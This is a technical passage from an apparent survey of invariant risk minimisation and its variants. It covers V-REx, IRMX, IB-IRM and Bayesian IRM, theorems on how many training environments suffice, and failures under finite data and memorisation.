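Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + κ · Var(Rᵉ(f)),

where κ is a penalty weight and the variance is taken over the training environments. If accuracy is higher in one environment because of an unstable feature, V-REx may raise the risk there in order to reduce the difference.

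The other version, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks. The weights must add up to 1 but can be negative, down to a set limit. Negative weights extend worst-case training beyond mixtures of the training environments. In the two-bit model, every predictor's risk is linear in β, so giving a weight of 14 to the environment with β = 0.25 and −13 to the one with β = 0.2 produces the risk at β = 0.9. The false predictor's training losses of 0.151 and 0.167 extrapolate to 0.38, its actual loss when colour reverses, while the shape predictor's loss stays at 0.18.

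Among predictors with exactly equal risks across environments, the shape predictor has the lowest risk in every version of the two-bit model, including those where scalar IRM fails. With a finite penalty, the weight κ still has to be large to favour the shape predictor. In the counterexample, ERM's two losses differ by only 0.011, so the shape predictor has a lower V-REx objective than ERM's predictor only when κ exceeds about 1,600.

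The same paper proves that equal risks can identify causes in a linear model. If a predictor has the wrong coefficient on some input, its risks can be equal only if every fixed value that interventions give that input solves the same quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so interventions that set each input to three different values are enough to rule out every wrong coefficient. The proof assumes that the data include all the causes of Y and that the noise in Y does not vary.

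When the noise does vary, equalising the risks can select exactly the wrong feature. In the regression example, the rule aX₁ + bX₂ has risk

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

The risk is the same in both environments only if the bracket is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. The only linear rule with equal risks is therefore Ŷ = X₂, which predicts Y from its effect and has a risk of 1 in each environment. The correct rule, Ŷ = X₁, has unequal risks because Y is noisier in the second environment. The paper acknowledges this weakness and reports that REx performed poorly on simulated regressions of this kind, where IRM succeeded.

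REx has an advantage when the inputs also change. On standard Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy against 66.9% for IRMv1, a difference within the variation between runs, using settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test environment. When the mix of labels, digits or colour shades also differed between the training environments, V-REx did clearly better. Under strong imbalance, none of 340 random combinations of settings brought IRMv1 above 50% accuracy. V-REx exceeded 50% in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the type of imbalance, so it was still very sensitive to its settings.

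### Combining the two conditions

Chen and colleagues add the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 and call the result IRMX. They state that for every α in the two-bit model, the combination recovers exactly the invariant predictors that exact IRM allows. For symmetric predictors, the reason is short. If a predictor passes the scalar test, E[f²] equals E[f·Y], and its loss simplifies to

½(1 − E[f·Y]).

Equal losses then mean equal values of E[f·Y], which is the MRI-v1 condition, and this forces the weight on colour to zero.

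IRMX has the weaknesses of both penalties it combines. In the regression example, no linear rule satisfies both conditions, because the only one with equal risks, Ŷ = X₂, fails the scalar test. IRMX also has two penalty weights to choose, which Chen and colleagues concede can make tuning harder. They therefore pair it with an optimiser that adjusts the penalty weights during training.

### Extrapolating the penalty itself

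*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) applies the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty. It starts from a theorem that a low enough training risk makes the penalty small, whatever features the model uses. If the total risk is at most δ, each squared derivative in the penalty is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative changes as the multiplier changes. If a derivative were larger, some change in the multiplier would take the risk below zero, which is impossible. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a tiny penalty while relying on unstable features.

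The theorem explains less when the labels are noisy. In the two-bit counterexample, it only guarantees that ERM's squared derivatives are below about 0.44, but they are about 0.000002. They are this small because the training environments are similar, not because the risk is low.

To extrapolate the penalty with negative weights, Yoshida and Slavakis need one that is linear in the data distribution, as risk is. The squared average derivative is not linear, so they square the derivative for each example first and then take the average:

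Jᵉ = E[(derivative of the example's loss)²].

They then either find the worst weighted sum of these quantities, as in MM-REx, or add their variance to their sum, as in V-REx.

The drawback of this change is that Jᵉ is at least as large as the original penalty and need not be zero for an invariant predictor. With squared loss in the two-bit counterexample, Jᵉ is 0.23 in both environments for the shape predictor, but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the false predictor. It is zero for the predictor that always outputs 0. The extrapolation must be strong enough to offset the false predictor's lower values. In the variance version, the shape predictor has a smaller penalty than the false predictor only if the variance is weighted above about 3,000. The image experiments used weights between 0.1 and 1, though with different data and much larger models.

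Those experiments still show some improvement over IRMv1. In simulated regressions, the model had to learn a coefficient of 1 for each cause and 0 for each effect. With two moderately similar environments, the worst-case version reduced the mean squared error of the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. With two very similar environments, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is about the error from setting all those coefficients to zero.

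On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters, the variance version raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, and the worst-case version reached 66.8%. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that the environment with the largest penalty keeps changing during worst-case training, which makes the gradients jump. During the last 50 passes through the data, the original IRMv1 penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy was lower than that of the new methods, whose penalties were larger. Yoshida and Slavakis averaged these results over only three runs and used data from the test environment to choose between models.

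## How many training environments does it take?

Even exact IRM can only compare the environments it has data from. If there are too few, an unstable feature can happen to have the same relation to the label in all of them, and the constraint allows the model to use it. In linear models, the number of environments sufficient to rule out such coincidences grows with the number of unstable features. Two can be enough under strong assumptions about how environments vary, but in some classification problems no number is enough. Most of these results assume unlimited data from each environment.

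### The original linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues consider a label Y = β·X + ε, where β·X depends only on the stable features. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the stable features, but it may be correlated with the unstable ones. Suppose that there are d inputs and that Φ is linear with rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent features. Their theorem requires more than

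d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position". Any predictor that satisfies the constraint in all of these environments then satisfies it in every possible environment.

The proof counts directions. If v is the whole predictor, the constraint requires Φ to discard the gradient of each environment's risk at v. Up to a constant factor, this gradient is

qᵉ = Σᵉ(v − β) − E[Xᵉεᵉ],

where Σᵉ contains the average products of the inputs with each other. A representation of rank r can discard at most d − r independent directions. General position means that, for every v other than β, the vectors qᵉ span more than d − r dimensions. No Φ of rank r can then discard them all, so β is the only predictor left.

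Spanning that many dimensions takes at least d − r + 1 environments. The required number is higher because some choice of v could make all the vectors lie in the same d − r dimensions. The first d − r vectors can span such a subspace, and each further vector must satisfy r equations to lie in it. With m environments, that makes r(m − d + r) equations for the d coefficients of v. When m exceeds d − r + d/r, the equations outnumber the coefficients, so they typically have no solution.

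With 20 inputs, the theorem requires more than 12 environments if Φ has rank 10, and more than 39 if it has rank 1. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 inputs and only three training environments, IRMv1 still recovered the coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. They suggest two environments are often enough because, in many problems, the average label given Φ(X) can match in both only if Φ extracts the stable features.

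The environments also have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as one environment. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable produces different environments, but it can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

### One environment per unstable dimension

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not determine what rank a solution of IRM will have, or what happens with fewer environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, addresses both questions with a simpler model of classification. The label y is +1 or −1. The stable features are Gaussian with mean yμ and a fixed variance. The dᵤ unstable features are Gaussian with mean yμᵉ and variance σₑ², which both depend on the environment. The classifier's input is an invertible function of all these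 features, and for now this function is linear.

They prove that the number of environments, E, has a threshold:

- If E is greater than dᵤ, every nonzero linear predictor that satisfies the constraint uses only stable features, under conditions that they describe as mild.
- If E is at most dᵤ and the unstable means are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best stable predictor. The global optimum of IRM therefore uses unstable features.

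Two unstable features can combine into one that passes as invariant across two environments. Suppose all variances are 1, and the unstable means are (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 2) in the other. For a single Gaussian feature with mean ya and variance s², and equally common labels, the best classifier multiplies the feature by 2a/s². This classifier is therefore the same in both environments if the ratio of mean to variance is the same. Neither unstable feature meets this condition by itself, but their projection onto the direction (2, 1)/√5 does, because it has mean 2/√5, or 0.894, and variance 1 in both environments.

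We now add a stable feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The table shows the accuracy of three predictors that all satisfy the constraint, both in training and in a test environment where the means of the unstable features change sign.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy with the means reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 69% | 69% |
| Unstable projection | 81% | 19% |
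| Both | 85% | 30% |

Exact IRM selects the last predictor because it has the lowest training risk. A third environment with means (1, 1) would rule it out, since the projection would have a mean of 1.34 there. A third environment with means (0.5, 1) would not help, because that point lies on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the projection would still have a mean of 0.894.

The second row of the table is an instance of another theorem. With at most dᵤ environments, a predictor that uses no stable features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor. The main requirement is that the shared unstable signal be stronger than the stable one, relative to the noise. Here the unstable signal has a mean of 0.894 and the stable signal has a mean of 0.5.

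Adding environments weakens this shared signal even while their number is below the threshold. Suppose the variances are 1 and the unstable means all have length 3 but point in perpendicular directions. Along the direction where all E environments have the same mean, that mean is 3/√E, which is 1.5 for four environments and 0.3 for a hundred. With fewer than 36 environments, the unstable signal is stronger than a stable feature with mean 0.5.

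Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the unstable ones allowed 99.8% as long as their means did not reverse. In five runs with up to six environments, IRM performed about as badly as ERM when the means reversed, though it occasionally found the stable solution with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the best stable predictor. However, training often collapsed to the ERM solution, and the researchers had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully to prevent this.

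The threshold is too low by one when the variances change as well as the means. One of the theorem's conditions is that a ratio computed from the means and variances must differ between at least two environments. With exactly dᵤ + 1 environments, this ratio is the same for all of them, so the condition cannot hold. For a concrete failure, take a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one unstable feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in one environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the other. The feature

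2.414 × stable + unstable

has a mean of 3.41 and a variance of 6.83 in the first environment, and a mean of 4.41 and a variance of 8.83 in the second. The ratio is 0.5 in both, so the feature passes as invariant. It gives 90% and 93% accuracy in training, against 84% for the stable feature, so exact IRM prefers it although there are more environments than unstable features. A third environment would normally rule it out.

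### Methods that need fewer environments

A requirement that grows with dᵤ is a serious obstacle for images, which may have thousands of unstable features. It arises partly because IRM compares only the average label given the features across environments, although in this model the whole distribution of the stable features within each label is the same in every environment.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses this extra regularity directly. One of its methods compares the average input for each label across environments. Any difference between these averages must come from the unstable features, so the method finds the directions in which the averages differ, removes those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. It needs dᵤ + 1 environments, or about dᵤ/k + 1 when there are k classes, because each class adds its own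 set of averages. With 100 unstable dimensions and 10 classes, it would need 11 environments instead of 101.

Another of their methods needs only two environments. Within each label, the covariance matrix of the inputs is a fixed matrix from the stable features plus σₑ² times a fixed matrix from the unstable ones. If σₑ² differs between the two environments, subtracting their covariance matrices leaves a multiple of the unstable matrix, which reveals all the unstable directions at once. The method would fail on the example with means (1, 0) and (0, 2) because the variances are equal.

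This shortcut relies on the unstable covariance changing only in scale. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow it to change in a more general, partly random way. They prove that IRM can still fail with dᵤ environments or fewer. In the same range, any linear classifier above a modest level of training accuracy is wrong at least half the time when the unstable means reverse. Their alternative divides the environments into small groups and works in rounds:

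1. Find the largest set of directions in which the inputs have the same covariance, within each label, in every environment of the first group.
2. Project the data onto those directions.
3. Repeat with the next group, until only as many dimensions remain as there are stable features.

An unstable direction may match across the environments in one group by coincidence, but is unlikely to match again in a new group. Each round therefore removes a constant fraction of the remaining unstable dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of dᵤ, the initial number of unstable dimensions. The number of stable features must be known in advance.

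Both papers show that the high number of environments comes from IRM, not from the data. But their methods both match distributions within each label, so they can discard shape along with colour if the mix of digits differs between environments.

### What changes when the representation is non-linear

Counting degrees of freedom works when the representation is a matrix, but a neural network can change its behaviour in one region without changing it elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to define a non-linear version of general position but could not prove that it would usually hold. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that for general non-linear representations, a low IRMv1 objective guarantees little about performance in new environments.

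The counterexample that prompted IRMv2 places a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each label in each environment. The balls are large enough that together they contain nearly all of the training examples. The representation keeps only the stable features inside the balls and all features outside them. The classifier on top is the one that ERM would choose, so the predictor matches the best stable predictor inside the balls and ERM's predictor outside.

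If there are 100 unstable dimensions, each with variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its mean. The theorem guarantees that at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside balls of radius 14.1. The gradient penalty is roughly proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is negligible, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable dimensions grows.

In a new environment whose mean is 18 units from every training mean, a typical example lies about 20.6 units from the centre of each ball, well outside it. Nearly all test examples therefore receive ERM's prediction. If the unstable correlations are also reversed and strong enough, the theorem implies an error rate above about 97%.

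Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear case, but the theorem proves only that a bad predictor with a nearly optimal objective exists, not that training would find it. With 50,000 training images, the expected number outside the balls in this example is 0.2, so the data would do almost nothing to make a network treat that region differently. The network's behaviour there would depend on its architecture and training. The same kind of construction could attach a bad rule to any predictor, including one trained by ERM, in regions without data. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap.

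Lu and colleagues prove a non-linear guarantee under stronger assumptions. They assume that hidden factors generate the inputs, and that the distribution of these factors, given the label and the environment, belongs to a broad class called the general exponential family. A type of generative network can then recover the factors up to simple transformations, which makes it possible to identify the direct causes of the label. However, this guarantee is for a different method from invariant risk minimisation, and its assumption about hidden factors is hard to check on images.

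### When two environments are enough

Proofs that need only two environments restrict how the environments can vary. In the two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments with the same α and different values of β determine which predictors are invariant for every β. This holds for both exact and scalar IRM, although scalar IRM also allows the false predictors that remain however many environments are added. The result agrees with the linear count because colour is the only unstable feature.

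The result extends to environments described by a parameter θ, which could be the strength of a colour link. Suppose the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probability of each combination is an *analytic* function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Then, for almost every choice of two training environments, a representation that satisfies exact IRM in both satisfies it for every θ.

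The proof uses the fact that an analytic function that is not identically zero is zero only on a set of measure zero, so a representation that isn't invariant almost never appears invariant across two randomly chosen environments. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so the set of environment pairs for which any such representation appears invariant also has measure zero. This argument does not work for scalar IRM, which has to rule out infinitely many predictors. The corresponding theorem requires training environments that fill a set of positive measure, and therefore infinitely many of them.

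Analyticity is a strong assumption because it lets behaviour in a small range of θ determine behaviour everywhere. Continuity is not enough, because colour could disagree with the label 20% of the time for every θ up to 0.25 and then gradually become less reliable. Colour would then be stable across all training environments with θ below 0.25, however many there were.

Two training environments can identify the stable predictor in theory but give only a weak training signal if they are nearly identical. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, and the IRMv1 objective is lower for the shape predictor than for a colour predictor only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 24.5. If the rates were 10% and 11%, λ would have to exceed about 3,000.

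### Classification problems that no number of environments solves

Exact IRM has no reason to reject the background when the animal is clearly visible, because the stable features then determine the label completely. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examine this case with two binary inputs. The label equals the stable input. The unstable input agrees with it with a probability p that varies between environments but is always above ½. A linear classifier gives the inputs weights a and b and predicts 1 when

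a·stable + b·unstable > ½(a + b).

Every classifier with a greater than |b| is right on all four possible inputs, so it has zero error in every training environment and satisfies the constraint for the 0–1 loss, which counts errors. Even with infinitely many environments of this kind, the constraint would not favour b = 0. These classifiers remain correct as long as the unstable input is 0 or 1. But if it could take the value 10 in a new environment, a classifier with a = 1 and b = 0.5 would predict 1 even when the stable input was 0.

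The key property here is *support*, the set of values a feature can take. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classification when the stable features determine the label, apart from random label noise at a fixed rate. They assume that, in training, the stable features are bounded and leave a gap on either side of the true boundary.

- If the stable features can take new values at test time, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every environment. Many boundaries fit through the gap, and new examples may fall where these boundaries disagree.
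- If all combinations of stable and unstable values at test time also occur in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even if their classifiers use unstable features.
- If the stable features take no new values but the unstable ones do, neither ERM nor IRM can guarantee success.

Linear regression is easier in this respect, because a line fitted to a bounded range of data also determines the predictions outside it.

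For the last case, Ahuja and colleagues add a term based on the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a representation should keep as little information as possible beyond what it needs to predict the label. Among the accurate predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. In the example with two binary inputs, keeping only the stable one leaves one bit of entropy, and keeping both leaves more. Entropy is difficult to minimise directly, so in practice they penalise the variance of the output, which gives an upper bound on it:

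Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (IRMv1 penalty) + γ · Var(Φ) ].

This method is called IB-IRM, or IB-ERM when λ = 0. Both provably succeed in the last case if the unstable features are linear functions of the stable ones plus bounded noise.

The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label depends on two binary stable features together, with some noise, and one binary unstable feature predicts it better in training. The unstable feature has one bit of entropy and the stable pair has two, so the bottleneck favours the unstable feature. IB-ERM can therefore fail when the stable features do not fully determine the label. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM still succeeds in linear regression, given more than 2d environments in general position.

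The table shows their results on three synthetic tests with three training environments, next to those of an oracle trained without the spurious correlation.

| Test | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (mean squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Classification, stable features determine the label (error rate) | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
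| Classification, stable features leave some doubt (error rate) | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 1% |

The first two rows match the theory. In the third row, every method performed about as well as guessing. On a task built from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, IB-IRM did worse than IB-ERM, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to tuning.

The bottleneck may also help by speeding up training. In the example with two binary inputs, gradient descent on ordinary risk eventually shrinks the unstable weight to zero relative to the stable one, but very slowly. For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, by the time the variance penalty has brought the ratio of the weights below 0.001, the ratio under ERM is provably still at least 0.09.

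### Conditions that replace a count

More recent work examines how environments differ rather than how many there are. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) tests this in simulations that add environments one at a time. Its method recovered the correct set of variables more often after an environment with different unstable relations was added. Adding a duplicate of the first environment brought at most a small improvement, which the paper attributes partly to the method's prior assumptions.

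*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) gives a condition for its own method to work when environments differ by random shifts added to the variables. Each environment has a matrix of the average products of pairs of shifts. For some choice of weights, the weighted average of these matrices minus their plain average must be positive definite. The paper proves that this condition is sufficient and nearly necessary.

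Under this condition, two environments can be better than three. Suppose there are three variables. If one environment shifts none of them and another shifts all three independently, putting all the weight on the second gives a weighted average twice the plain one, so the condition holds. Now suppose each of three environments shifts a different variable by the same typical amount. A weighted average could exceed the plain one only if all three weights were above ⅓, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

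Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, divides the usual requirement of "sufficiently diverse" environments into two conditions that can fail separately. First, any set of variables containing a direct or indirect effect of Y must predict Y differently in at least two environments. Second, any set that omits a direct cause of Y must do the same. If both conditions hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects, and the direct causes alone form the smallest such set. If the environments disturb only the effects of Y, the second condition can fail no matter how many environments there are, and a set that omits a cause may pass as invariant.

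Patel's theorem compares the whole distribution of Y given the variables, while IRM compares only its average. The theorem also assumes that the noise in Y is the same in every environment, so it does not cover the regression example with one cause and one effect. The two conditions specify which differences the environments must reveal, but not how to design environments diverse enough to reveal them.

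*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify a whole causal graph if the causal mechanisms are the same in all three, the graph has no cycles, and the noise can be recovered from the observed variables. This result is about causal discovery, so it does not lower the number of environments that IRM needs.

People rarely know whether their environments meet any of these conditions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) warns that with too little variation, a loss with an invariance penalty can have several local minima, and training may settle on a representation that is not invariant. It calls for methods that return several candidate models and choose one only when the data are enough to identify it. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*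 (2025) shows how this could work for a choice between two input variables. With two environments, its method divided the probability between two sets of variables that were both invariant across those environments. After a third environment was added, only one set remained.

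## What goes wrong with finite data and large networks?

Most of the theorems so far assume unlimited data from each environment. With finite samples, small errors in the data can leave no useful predictor that satisfies an exact constraint. The opposite problem occurs when a large network memorises the training labels, because predictors that rely on unstable features then satisfy the constraint too.

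### When only the zero predictor qualifies

In one example of the two-bit model, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in all three training environments, while colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. Exact IRM and scalar IRM both select the shape predictor. Kamath and colleagues then move each rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
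|---|---|---|---|
| Shape disagrees with the label | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.251 |
| Colour disagrees with the label | 0.105 | 0.195 | 0.302 |
| Best multiple of shape | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.498 |

The best multiple of shape now differs between environments, so the only predictor that still passes the scalar test in all three is the one that always outputs 0, and scalar IRM selects it. Errors of this size are realistic, since with 7,500 examples in an environment, the observed rate for shape typically differs from the true rate by about 0.005.

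With only the first two of these environments, a nonzero solution remains, with a weight of about 0.40 on shape and −0.08 on colour. Adding the third environment removes this solution. In theory, more environments help identify the stable features, but in a finite sample they also make an exact constraint harder to satisfy.

IRMv1 tolerates small errors because its penalty weight λ is finite. Over the three altered environments, the squared derivatives of the predictor 0.5·shape sum to 0.000051, and its total risk is 0.374 lower than the zero predictor's. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective only when λ exceeds about 7,300. Similarly, when Kamath and colleagues solve IRMv1 for increasing λ, the solutions for the original and altered environments stay close until the altered one suddenly drops to zero.

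The largest safe λ depends on the amount of data. The predictor 0.5·shape has a risk 0.125 below that of the zero predictor, but in an environment with n examples, sampling noise adds 0.1875/n on average to its squared derivative. This noise cancels the advantage when λ reaches about 0.67n. A larger dataset allows a larger λ, which removes more of the unstable feature, but an infinite λ would also remove the stable feature. Kamath and colleagues suggest that IRMv1 may approach the solution for unlimited data if λ grows with n at a suitable rate, but they do not prove this or give the rate. They also suggest relaxing exact IRM so that the classifier only has to come within ε of the best one in each environment, but how to implement this is an open question.

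### How much data IRM needs compared with ERM

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues analyse a relaxed problem of this kind, which minimises the risk among predictors whose gradient penalty is at most ε. The table shows how many examples are enough for each method to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the number of candidate predictors, L and L′ are upper bounds on the loss and its derivative for a single example, and ν is the excess risk we are willing to accept.

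| Setting | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) |
| Some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it | no amount removes the bias | (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ) |

Under covariate shift, IRM and ERM need almost the same amount of data when H is large, because the term containing H dominates and differs only by a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. In the other setting, the result covers linear and polynomial models with enough varied environments, where IRM's coefficients are within √ε of the stable ones. Halving that distance requires dividing ε by four, which takes 16 times as much data. ERM converges at the same rate under covariate shift.

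Without these assumptions about the data, IRM may need far more examples, because the bound contains 1/κ² in place of 1/ε², where κ is the gap between ε and the nearest penalty of any candidate. If one candidate's penalty is just above ε, the sample must be large enough to rule it out. All these bounds also grow with log H, so they offer little reassurance about a network flexible enough to fit any set of labels.

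Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better. In the other three versions, IRM had the lower test error, and ERM still did poorly with more data. IRM did worst when colour was linked to the noise in the labels instead of to the labels themselves. Its error in that version was 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

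### Memorising the labels satisfies the constraint

If a network reaches zero loss on every training example, no classifier can have a lower loss, so the network's classifier is the best one in each environment and the exact constraint holds. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because the loss is at its minimum. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any such network solves both exact IRM and IRMv1, whichever features it relies on. This is the extreme case of Yoshida and Slavakis's theorem that a low training risk makes the penalty small.

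With cross-entropy loss, a network can get very close to zero loss but never reach it. If it gives every training label a logit of 10 in the correct direction, the derivative is about −0.00045 in each environment, so even with λ = 10,000 the penalty adds only 0.002 to the objective. In Colored MNIST, the best shape predictor has no penalty but a loss of 0.56, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. The objective therefore strongly favours the network that has memorised the wrong labels.

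Lin and colleagues observed this during ordinary training on Colored MNIST. They computed the IRM penalty at each step without training on it, and measured how many test predictions were vulnerable to a change of colour. The networks learned colour first, then shape, and finally memorised individual labels. By the end, the penalty had almost vanished, although 60% to 70% of test predictions were still vulnerable. It vanished sooner in larger networks and with less data. When they trained with IRMv1 and two related penalties, these penalties also fell to nearly zero, while 20% to 40% of predictions remained vulnerable.

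Colour alone gives 85% accuracy on average in the two training environments, and no rule based on shape and colour can do better. With 10,000 training images and no weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95% accuracy in training and 22% in testing. It must have memorised some of the training labels to exceed 85%.

### When fitting every example rules out invariance

Even if the penalty accepts too many models that fit all the training data, a better method might be able to select an invariant one. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that this can be impossible, even for linear classifiers. In their model, the label y is −1 or 1, and the input is

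x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + Gaussian noise.

The vector μ_c is the stable signal, and μ_s is an unstable signal perpendicular to it. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and varies by environment. Training uses two environments, the first with θ = 1, and fewer examples than the input has dimensions. A classifier's *robust error* is its highest error rate over all values of θ.

For some signal strengths and a large enough number of dimensions, three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

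- There is a method that finds a classifier with a robust error below any chosen target.
- It is possible to classify every training example correctly with a clear margin.
- Any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data, and that separates them with more than a given margin, has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement holds even though an invariant classifier that separates the data exists. The vector μ_c itself is one, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate the data. The proof has four steps:

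1. When the number of dimensions is large, directions that are not combinations of training examples reveal almost nothing about μ_c or μ_s. Only the part of the classifier that is a weighted sum of training examples matters.
2. To classify every example correctly with a margin, the classifier must put substantial total weight on the examples from the first environment.
3. Each of those examples contains μ_s, so the classifier acquires a component along μ_s. If the stable signal is weak enough, this component is larger than the one along μ_c.
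4. For some negative θ, the two contributions then cancel and the error rate is 50%.

A classifier that does not have to fit every example can avoid this failure at the second step by giving the first environment less weight. The theorem shows that no method that always fits the training data perfectly can offer a general guarantee of invariance. It concerns linear models with particular signal strengths, so it does not show that every large network will fail.

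IRMv1 is at risk because it favours large margins. Wald and colleagues prove that on separable data, with logistic loss and weight decay that shrinks to zero, its solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin. In their simulations, with 800 examples from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0, IRMv1 and similar methods beat ERM when the data had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all of them fitted the training data perfectly, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

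Their alternative splits the data in half. It trains a separate classifier for each environment on one half, then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining them, subject to an invariance condition. Because the second stage fits only two numbers, it cannot memorise its half of the data. In the simulations, the method's robust error stayed low as the number of dimensions grew.

Wald and colleagues also tried the idea on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Instead of IRMv1's penalty, they used a fairness penalty meant to make the rate of missed waterbirds similar on both backgrounds. Applied directly, the penalty stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features and could fit all the training data. In the two-stage method, it narrowed the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

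### Bayesian and sparse versions

Lin and colleagues try to prevent overfitting by replacing the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. For a given representation Φ, their method, Bayesian IRM, estimates one distribution qᵉ from each environment's data Dᵉ, and a shared distribution q from the pooled data. The penalty for environment e is

E[log p(Dᵉ | w, Φ)] with w drawn from qᵉ, minus the same average with w drawn from q.

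The penalty measures how much better classifiers from the environment's own distribution, qᵉ, fit its data than classifiers from the shared distribution, q. If Φ contains only stable features, qᵉ and q converge as data accumulate, and the penalty tends to zero. With little data, both distributions are wide, so the penalty does not depend on a single classifier that happens to fit the sample.

Two shortcuts make the calculation practical. The method gets the mean of each qᵉ with one gradient step from the mean of q. It also uses the same random numbers to sample from both distributions, so much of the noise cancels when it subtracts one average from the other. Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 with a small network and 1.1 times as long with ResNet-18.

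Bayesian IRM had its largest advantage when data were scarce. The table shows test accuracy on Colored MNIST, and its last row is for training on data without the spurious correlation.

| Training images | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| No spurious correlation | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

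Bayesian IRM also lost less accuracy with larger networks. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units lowered REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%, but Bayesian IRM's only from 67.4% to 63.5%. Simpler remedies did not match Bayesian IRM. Ten times the usual weight decay raised IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6% to 49.8%, and early stopping added only about one point.

These results are strong, but the theory behind them shows only that stable features make the penalty vanish when data are unlimited. No theorem shows that a small penalty implies stable features in a finite sample. The distribution is only over the classifier, so a sufficiently flexible Φ could still memorise the labels and make both averages equally good.

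Another approach is to make the model sparse. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that large networks are easier to train, but that overfitting damages IRM much more than it damages ERM. Their method trains under a sparsity constraint, which in its strictest form (L₀) limits how many features or parameters may be nonzero. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, give what they call the first correct analysis of how well sparse IRM selects invariant features from a finite sample.

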